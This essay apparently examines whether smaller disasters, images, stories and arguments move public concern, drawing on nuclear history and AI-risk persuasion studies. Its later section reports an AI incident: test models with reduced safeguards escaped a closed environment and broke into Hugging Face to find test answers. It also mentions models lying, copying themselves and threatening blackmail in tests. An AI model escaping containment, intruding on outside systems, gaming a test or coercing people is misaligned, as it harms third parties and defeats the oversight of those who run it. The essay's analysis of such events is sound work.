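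A disaster may sometimes move people who don't blame climate change for it, though the Californian votes show no such effect. People who had recently been exposed to extreme weather paid more attention to carbon than others did if they hardly blamed climate change for such weather, but less if they blamed it strongly. Wyss and colleagues suggest that the second group may already have been giving the subject all the attention they could, or may have been avoiding it out of fear. Cologna and colleagues also found that exposure to droughts, floods and wildfires was associated with more support for climate policy mainly among people who did not blame climate change, but they found the reverse for heatwaves and tropical cyclones.

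Researchers agree more about blame than about exposure, but neither of these two studies randomly assigned beliefs or measured fear. *Aligning attitudes and actions* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that experiencing extreme weather makes people more concerned about the environment and more active in protecting it. Governments seem less responsive. According to the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, Sam Rowan of Concordia University found that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to produce climate reforms at any level of government worldwide.

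### Escaping by luck

A smaller event may also be a near miss, which Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, define as an event that could well have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argued that managers learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because they count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards.

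Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested how near misses affect people's precautions, using members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters. In one part, participants who had escaped damage by chance bought less flood insurance than the others, and some bought none. In another, people who had previously escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate. The experts made the same mistake as everyone else, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

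It was a mistake because the participants already had information suggesting the risk was high. If a storm has a one in three chance of flooding a house, a family that stayed dry in the last such storm faces the same chance in the next. Dillon told Newswise that people may recognise the part luck played and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. They can take the same event as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant, as Dillon's group explains on PreventionWeb. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen tend to take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful.

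Those experiments used imagined storms. Hurricane Dorian, a storm of the strongest category, was a real near miss in 2019, when it was forecast to strike Florida and then turned away. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 people in threatened areas as the storm approached, and a follow-up survey of 255 of them some months later. The respondents worried less about flooding in the second survey, as almost anyone would once the threat had passed. Nobody had surveyed them before the storm formed, so the results cannot show whether Dorian left them less worried than they had been before it.

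*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict Dillon and Tinsley. It combines seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a student picked a house in one of three villages and earned points unless a disaster struck the house. One village was safe. In another, a disaster came about once in 100 rounds and hit 90 per cent of the houses. In the third, one came about once in 10 rounds and hit 9 per cent. A house in either risky village therefore had the same 0.9 per cent chance of damage in each round.

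In the game, students whose own house was hit were much more likely to move away than those who had watched a disaster strike their neighbours, but the near miss did make students slightly more cautious. This may be because the game marked every damaged house with a black square, so students who escaped could see what had almost happened to them. A hurricane that turns out to sea leaves no damage for people to see.

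The students also reacted more strongly to a single large disaster than to frequent small ones, although the risk was equal. If people react to AI the same way, a long series of minor incidents will alarm them less than one big incident that does as much harm in total. But the students were only losing points in a game, and a person who had lost a house might behave differently.

Alarm after a real disaster can be strong but brief. In the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Americans bought 53 per cent more new federal flood insurance policies than before. By 2008 new purchases had fallen back to their old level.

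### Two bombs at Bikini

In 1946 the US Navy wanted to know how well ships could withstand an atomic bomb. It moved the people of Bikini to another atoll, anchored more than 90 surplus and captured ships in the lagoon, and invited reporters and foreign observers, including Soviets. Franck's committee had proposed a demonstration in a similar place a year earlier.

Many people expected something far worse than a naval test. The commander, Vice Admiral William Blandy, assured the public that the explosion would not blow a hole in the bottom of the sea. On 1 July a plane dropped a bomb about as powerful as the one used on Nagasaki. It missed its aiming point by several hundred metres and sank five ships. Most of the fleet stayed afloat, and many of the reporters, watching from miles away, were disappointed. On 25 July the navy exploded a second bomb under water, which threw up an enormous column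 of spray and sank an aircraft carrier and a battleship.

William Laurence, the science reporter of The New York Times, had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an accompanying plane. After coming home from the Bikini tests, he wrote in early August that the awe people had felt before the tests had "largely evaporated" and that relief had taken its place. He thought people had lived with a nightmare for almost a year and were glad of any excuse to be rid of it.

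Eberhart's surveys cast doubt on part of this, because she described the same low level of worry in June, before the first explosion, and in August, after the second. Laurence was probably right that the public was calm in August, but about half of it had been calm before the tests began. The tests may have given people a reason for a feeling they already had. Still, the surveys could have missed a modest drop in fear, and they covered worry, which is not quite the same as awe.

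Any comfort people took from the ships that stayed afloat was mistaken. The ships carried goats, pigs and rats but no sailors, so reporters saw bent steel and had no sick crew to interview. The underwater explosion had drenched the surviving ships in radioactive water, and if there had been a crew, the men on a ship that looked sound might have been dying. Sailors scrubbed the ships for weeks without making them safe, and the government cancelled a third test. David Bradley, a doctor who had measured the radiation there, described the contamination in a bestselling book two years later, but fallout did not become a subject of mass protest until Castle Bravo.

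### When a smaller event alarms, reassures or changes nothing

The table sets out what people seem to do after different sorts of smaller event, and whether anyone has shown it.

| The smaller event | What people do | Shown or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| It harms people who already believe in the larger danger | They support more action | Shown for votes near Californian wildfires |
| It harms people who blame it on something else | They change little | Partly shown: blame and support go together, but nobody has proved which causes which |
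| It misses them, and they think they were never in much danger | They take more risks | Shown with imagined storms, among experts too |
| It misses them, and they think it almost happened | They take more care | Shown in experiments, though the effect was small in the computer game |
| It harms a few people at a time, many times over | They react less than to one large disaster | Shown with students playing for points |
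| It is milder than they had expected | They relax | Guessed from Laurence's account of Bikini |
| Its worst effects are invisible | They relax until someone measures or describes them | Guessed from Bikini and Castle Bravo |

The hurricane research is the most rigorous, but it is also the least like the warning-shot argument, because it studies how people who have escaped one hurricane prepare for another. The argument requires a limited harm to make people fear a much larger one of a different kind. The climate research comes closer, since voters have to connect a local wildfire with the future of the planet, and experience has weak and uneven effects on their views. The connection would be at least as hard to make after an AI disaster. Even if investigators traced a deadly cyberattack to an AI system beyond doubt, the public could still regard it as a cybersecurity problem.

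AI incidents that do little damage are especially easy to interpret in two ways. When a model breaks out of a closed test and its makers catch it, a worried person can say it almost got away, and a confident one can say the safeguards worked. The experiments imply that the second interpretation would leave people less careful than if they had never heard of the incident, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

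Fear of a smaller harm might also reduce fear of a larger one. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers received an unfavourable forecast for the coming season. They became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. She concludes that people may have a limited capacity for worry. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect for AI, but their experiment tested only whether extinction warnings reduce concern about smaller harms.

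Even people who become alarmed may stop after one response, which Weber calls the single action bias. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to either change how they grew their crops, insure against falling prices, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one, because the first step made them feel safer. Americans' loss of interest in the bomb after the 1963 test treaty may be another example.

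## Can pictures, stories and arguments stand in for an event?

People who fear an AI catastrophe cannot arrange a small disaster as a warning, and few would want to, so they have to rely on pictures, stories and arguments. People who warned of nuclear war used these too, but they could also point to Hiroshima, so it is hard to tell how much effect a picture or a story had by itself. That effect is easier to test with AI, because there has been no comparable disaster.

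### How a cloud came to stand for the bomb

Americans took about ten years to settle on the mushroom cloud as the picture of the bomb. *The Atomic Sublime* (Hales, 1991) compares two photographs printed in *Life*. An amateur took the first above Nagasaki with a smuggled camera, after the plane had banked away from the blast and its scientific cameras had failed. It shows a grainy, slanting column that could be a tornado or a refinery fire. A professional working for the Atomic Energy Commission took the second, printed in May 1955. It shows a desert test at the moment the cloud looked most like a mushroom, with lit cacti in the foreground that echo its shape.

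In 1945 "mushroom" was one description among many. *Life*'s writers also called the clouds "a tremendous, ugly waterspout" and "a white puff". In his report on Nagasaki, William Laurence compared the cloud to a totem pole, a decapitated monster growing a new head, and a flower with a creamy-white petal. Hales notes that Laurence left out the horror below. Hales also argues that comparisons with weather and flowers made the bomb seem like a marvel of nature, which let readers avoid asking who was responsible for it.

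The usual picture of the first atomic test, in New Mexico, shows the fireball a few milliseconds after the explosion, not the mushroom cloud. Wellerstein (2012), in *Trinity’s cloud (1945)*, guesses that whoever chose the picture was more impressed by the fireball, because a mushroom cloud with nothing beside it for scale looks like the cloud from many other large explosions.

The main complaint about pictures of the mushroom cloud is that they show no people. According to *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future*, the cloud is a real effect of the weapon but "completely displaces the scenes of human destruction" underneath. The hundreds of test photographs that magazines printed in the 1950s and 1960s made this worse. Each one recalled Nagasaki but showed an explosion that the military had planned and controlled, so the cloud came to suggest an advancing technology more than a ruined city.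 Americans also used atomic names for ordinary things, including a sweet called the Atomic Fireball and a high school team called the Atomics.

Some people tried to put the victims back into pictures of the bomb. A few months after the war Robert Osborn, who had drawn safety cartoons for the US Navy, drew a mushroom cloud with a smirking skull for a face. In the 1950s *The Family of Man*, an American photography exhibition, toured the world with a large picture of a mushroom cloud. In Japan the organisers replaced it with Yosuke Yamahata's photographs of Nagasaki, according to *The Nuclear Family of Man*. When the emperor visited the exhibition in Tokyo, they hid Yamahata's pictures behind a curtain, and then removed them.

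People on the ground photographed the cloud too. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center describes a student named Fukada, who took four pictures from a window 2.7 kilometres from the hypocentre, probably within 20 minutes of the explosion. Masami Oki, who worked at the naval arsenal in Kure, took one about 40 minutes after the explosion. He had first thought that an ammunition store had blown up. None of these photographs became the best-known image of the bomb.

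One famous photograph of the "mushroom cloud" over Hiroshima shows smoke from the burning city about three hours after the bombing, as Atomic Archive's *Atomic Bomb Cloud over Hiroshima* explains. Gizmodo, citing a New York Times report, pointed out that a prize-winning history of the bomb, the Associated Press and the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum had all presented it as the explosion. The correct caption is more disturbing, because people were dying in those fires, but from a plane the smoke looks much like the cloud from the explosion.

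Arnold and Krenčeyová (2024), in *Un-Stereotyping Nuclear Weapons?*, a guide for journalists written for the disarmament organisation Lex International, complain that editors use mushroom clouds and missile tests as default pictures and show hardly any people except male leaders. They think the mushroom cloud makes an explosion look like the end, when for survivors it is the start of the suffering. Old black-and-white pictures of Hiroshima, on the other hand, make the danger look like history. The guide recommends showing survivors and their later activism, uranium miners, and communities near test sites.

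Arnold and Krenčeyová argue mostly from examples and describe the benefits of such pictures only as possible effects. The American experience is a reason for caution, since *Life* published photographs of Hiroshima's injured in 1952 and no movement followed.

### Robots and glowing brains

Articles about AI are often illustrated with a white humanoid robot, a glowing blue brain or a still from *The Terminator*. Better Images of AI, a project run by the British non-profit We and AI with several partners, offers editors free alternatives. Its organisers say science-fiction pictures mislead readers about what AI is and hide the people who build and use it. Pictures of the mushroom cloud draw a similar complaint because they also leave out people.

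A photograph of a mushroom cloud records a real explosion. The Hiroshima smoke picture carried the wrong caption for decades, but it was still evidence that a city had burned. A picture of a robot with red eyes is evidence only of what an artist or film crew imagined. Someone who doubts that AI could kill large numbers of people learns nothing from the robot picture, and may conclude that the whole worry comes from films.

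Whether these pictures change what readers believe is mostly guesswork. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people treat AI as if it had a human mind, and attributes this partly to human-like features, such as eyes, and decades of science fiction. So a picture of a robot above an article could plausibly encourage the same mistake, but the review does not test news pictures.

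The closest good experiment tested words rather than pictures. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans without a computing background passages about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Some passages used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and others described the same systems without it. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions of AI. If a page full of human-like language has so little effect, one robot picture may not have much either. But people have been seeing pictures of robots for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could matter even if a single session does not.

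Transcripts are the closest thing AI has to a photograph of the mushroom cloud. When researchers publish what a model wrote during a test, or a family publishes a chatbot's messages to their son, readers can see exactly what the system produced. But a transcript is much harder to take in at a glance than a photograph, and transcripts of laboratory tests record behaviour in situations that researchers made up.

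### Describing the disaster in advance

Two works published in 2025 try to make up for the lack of a real event by telling a story of how one could happen. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows an invented American company as its AI takes over the work of AI research. In one ending the company keeps going, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other the company slows down and people keep control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it and destroys humanity.

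A story like this describes how the disaster would happen, which a percentage cannot do. It also lets a sceptic identify the first step they don't believe.

Every added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any flood that fits the second description also fits the first. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Its writers can reply that it is one route among many, but readers may not take it that way.

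Critics can mistake a scenario for a confident forecast. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within ten years. But *AI 2027* has an ending in which people stay in charge, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive. Casual readers are at least as likely to remember a scenario as a single confident forecast, and to dismiss all of it if the dates turn out wrong.

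Vivid stories may also draw attention to the wrong danger. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about but do not necessarily describe "where the greatest risk lies". The objection applies to nuclear stories too. In August 1945 Americans pictured their own cities flattened, but fallout became a widespread worry only in the 1950s.

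H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* is still the best historical example of what a story can do before the event. It did not worry the public, but it alarmed the physicist Leo Szilard, who had the knowledge to see that it might come true. Szilard read the novel in 1932, and when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year, he tried to keep his patent secret. He later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

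*AI 2027* and Sable may have found such readers, but there is little evidence of how they affected anyone else. In November 2025, after both had appeared, Trippenbach and colleagues judged that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Experiments with shorter texts give a better idea of how much words can move people.

### What short readings do

In the largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ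 in topic but not in style.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after allowing for the number of tests. In the first experiment the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause everyday harms by 0.18, so part of their effect may have been general unease about AI. Whichever headlines they read, people still thought everyday harms were more likely.

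Hou and colleagues found a larger effect with a longer text. Besides the passages about chatbots and recommendation systems, they had 97 people read a packet they called "Doomsday". Its seven or eight pages came from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. The results include only readers who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

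On a five-point scale, where higher meant better, these readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence that safety testing works fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Readers of the other packets became slightly more positive on both questions, so being asked about AI twice does not by itself explain the fall.

The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier questions used mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the statement that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as expected with stronger statements, but by only 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The Doomsday packet may therefore have made people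 more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues had included it only to check whether a single session could change opinions at all.

The packet also contained more than forecasts. The blackmail test was actually run, though the company in it was invented, and another passage included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Some of the effect could have come from the record of what a model did, and some from the comparison with a weapon that people fear.

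Experts moved less, if they moved at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four short passages, chosen at random:

- Stuart Russell's explanation of why researchers fear advanced AI
- a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
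- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI
- a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction, for comparison

Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. No passage produced a change that Field could distinguish from chance, not even Aschenbrenner's, the closest of the four to *AI 2027*. One participant complained that a passage offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

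Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled views of AI, either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might not control. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. This may be because learning about safety research makes experts worry, or because worried experts have more reason to learn about it.

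### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present, who filled in a survey both before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

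The average answer rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, but people had chosen from seven bands, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the median was recorded as the middle of a band. A few people moving from one of those bands to the next could therefore raise it by 20 points.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but this explanation rests on only two people.

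The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the end of humanity. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can worry interested newcomers, but very weak evidence about people who would not have come.

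### Belief an hour later

The table divides each of the main changes by the full width of its scale to make them comparable. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

| What people read or heard | What they rated | Average change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines | AI's capacity to cause catastrophe | up 0.25–0.28 points | 6–7% |
| Seven or eight pages of warnings | AI's effect on society | down 0.40 points | 10% |
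| One short passage, read by experts | Nine statements about AI | none detected | – |
| A talk and discussion of about an hour | Probability of catastrophe | up 6.4 percentage points | about 6% |

People gave all of these answers soon after reading or listening, and none of the four studies questioned them again weeks later. Nearly all the results also concern what people said they believed. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the findings in their article concern beliefs. At Harvard, 93 per cent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority before Soares spoke, so his talk had little room to raise agreement. The survey did not ask what anyone planned to do about it.

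Opinions formed in an hour may also change as soon as people hear a good counterargument. When Sagan and Valentino showed people arguments for and against using nuclear weapons, most of the effects shrank or vanished. The Harvard audience heard some opposing arguments from Kestin and the average still rose, but Soares was there to answer them.

Koch and Wells's descriptions of what nuclear weapons do to civilians had a much bigger effect, roughly halving approval of a president's strike. The figures are not directly comparable, because their readers judged one particular act, while the people who read about AI mostly rated a technology in general. The result is still encouraging for anyone trying to convey such harm in writing, since Koch and Wells's readers met no survivor.

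But doctors had learned much of what those descriptions contained by treating and studying the injured of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Someone writing about an AI catastrophe has no such patients and has to invent them, as the scenarios do, or rely on readers' fear of something else, as the Doomsday packet did when it mentioned nuclear weapons.

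## The AI warnings of 2025 and 2026 as a test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which gave people who warn about AI a real event to point to. Nobody was injured. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached far more people than any earlier one from inside the industry.

Each view of how people come to act on AI leads to a different forecast for the months that followed. Someone who thinks people need a disaster first would expect a break-in without casualties to change little. Someone who thinks a clear explanation is enough would expect the insiders to persuade people. Someone who would start from familiar harms would expect jobs, children and electricity bills to matter more than the break-in or the insiders. That autumn's polls and legislative bills are a rough test of these forecasts.

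### The break-in

Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion that an AI system had driven "end to end". The company did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. They were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they found a way out and went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

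The known damage was small. The models reached some internal datasets and login details, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public. The story became more worrying in August, when OpenAI published a technical account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had also got into other outside services. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

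### A warning, a blunder or an advertisement

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the incident "the clearest warning shot so far". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes the case at more length. Researchers had caught earlier models lying or trying to copy themselves in controlled tests, but these models attacked a real company, and OpenAI took days to notice. The column concludes that companies no longer fully control their best models.

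Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face intrusion as a badly run test. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A Georgetown researcher, quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, said that in several of the other intrusions the front door had been left open. The models also had not chosen their own goal. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge says that they followed the goal they had been given "in the cleverest way" they could think of. OpenAI could still identify the models and cut off their access, which it could not do with a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

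A third group complained about publicity. Some people online thought the whole thing was a stunt, which is hard to believe because the victim had reported the intrusion to the police before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The stronger complaint is about how OpenAI told the story. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She meant that it drew attention to the models' abilities and away from the company's conduct. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its product.

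The first two readings are compatible. OpenAI did leave the models poorly guarded, and the models did use that to attack a company nobody had told them to attack. The carelessness is not much comfort, since the same people will be guarding stronger models. It is harder to judge how much skill the escape took. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) blames the panic on reporters who repeated the industry's account, and points out that METR, which tests AI models and investigated this case, could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. But Higgins goes too far in doubting that the models were "hacking", because Hugging Face had not given them permission to enter its systems.

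The break-in only partly fits the checklist for warning shots. It was sudden, and OpenAI itself settled whether AI was responsible, which is usually hard to prove. But it was hardly visceral, because it hit a company's database and there was no injured person for a reporter to follow.

### The insiders

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

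Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

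*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of three such resignations. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days. View counts don't show how many people read a post, and the three counts cover different periods, but a gap this large needs explaining, and the argument itself had barely changed since 2023.

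Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. A majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, so by September a critic of the industry had a ready audience. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views don't show whether Coxon was right. The break-in is a third possible explanation, since Coxon's readers had been reading about escaped models for weeks.

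Coxon's testimony also differs from that of the hibakusha because no AI catastrophe has happened for him to describe. He could describe how the companies behave and what his former colleagues believe, and he told the BBC that the people building the technology are "genuinely frightened". His position is closer to that of the Chicago scientists who signed Franck's report in 1945.

### What people told pollsters

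Several polls have asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, and their results range from 27 to 73 per cent. YouGov (2023) asked its own version of the question. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the result. Another YouGov survey, in early 2026, asked about technology in general. A June 2026 poll for The Argument surveyed registered voters. Two more polls followed in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the first, which was for Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the second.

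| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 43% very or somewhat |
| October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| February–March 2026 | How concerned are you that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat |
| May–June 2026 | How likely is AI to drive humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
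| 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

The questions in this table differ too much to show a trend. SmarterArticles comes close to claiming a rising one when it says that the September warnings moved the numbers, but the same reading would have fear halving between October and June for no apparent reason. People can be concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely, as most are about a house fire. "Threaten" is weaker than "destroy". Someone might call a one-in-twenty risk moderate without calling the outcome likely. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain" and 20 per cent called the risk significant. If those 37 per cent are comparable with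 October's 53, fear fell.

Only repeated questions can show a change, and the few that exist give little support to the idea of a sudden one. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats the 2023 question. Concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 among conservatives. The rise could have come at any time in those three years, and anyone attributing it to the break-in and the resignations would have to explain why conservatives' concern barely changed. Politics may explain it better. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56.

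Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from the spring, although the break-in, the letter and Coxon's resignation had come in between. Fear of catastrophe could still have grown, since a person might hear about rogue models without changing what they expect of AI at home and at work.

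The best record of opinion before the events is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, though its last few days overlapped with the first reports from Hugging Face. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, which supports the view that people react most to what they can see near home.

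Other September poll questions had similar results. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, as happened in the break-in.

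### Trying the warnings on small groups

Engagious ran the only direct comparison of the two kinds of warning. It used dial tests, in which people register their reactions to a message while they listen, and tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. On 28 and 29 July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

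For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The first groups had treated the danger as conjecture, but it now seemed real, including to conservatives.

This result fits the idea that people want proof that a harm is possible before they consider how likely it is. It also shows that an event does not persuade people who have not heard of it. About three weeks after OpenAI's announcement made headlines around the world, these people still needed someone to tell them about it.

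The test has serious weaknesses, though. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no count of its participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing a weak passage about AI making people dumber with a stronger one about AI being dehumanising. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. The first script also quoted company chiefs, and in Quinnipiac's poll 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, 26 per cent thought these leaders' warnings were marketing, although about half thought them sincere. An engineer who had resigned might have been more persuasive than Altman.

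### From fear to action

The government had begun to intervene before the break-in. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, according to Klonick, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

The first response in Congress to the break-in came on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's disclosure, when Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A bill produced that quickly must have been largely ready beforehand, as Kefauver's drug bill was when thalidomide became a scandal.

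Klonick thinks a kill switch is the wrong remedy, because it assumes an overpowering machine. In her view, the incident exposed a company that had turned off its own safeguards with no outside supervision, and most existing and proposed rules do not cover models that companies use only internally. She would rather have independent audits, liability for harm to others and compulsory incident reports. The bill also requires incident reports, so the two approaches overlap more than her criticism suggests.

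Part of the industry drew a different lesson. Hugging Face had turned to Chinese models to defend itself because the US government had made American companies restrict what their best models could do in cybersecurity. On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for defence. Pessimists about warning shots had predicted that people would respond to harm from AI by asking for more AI.

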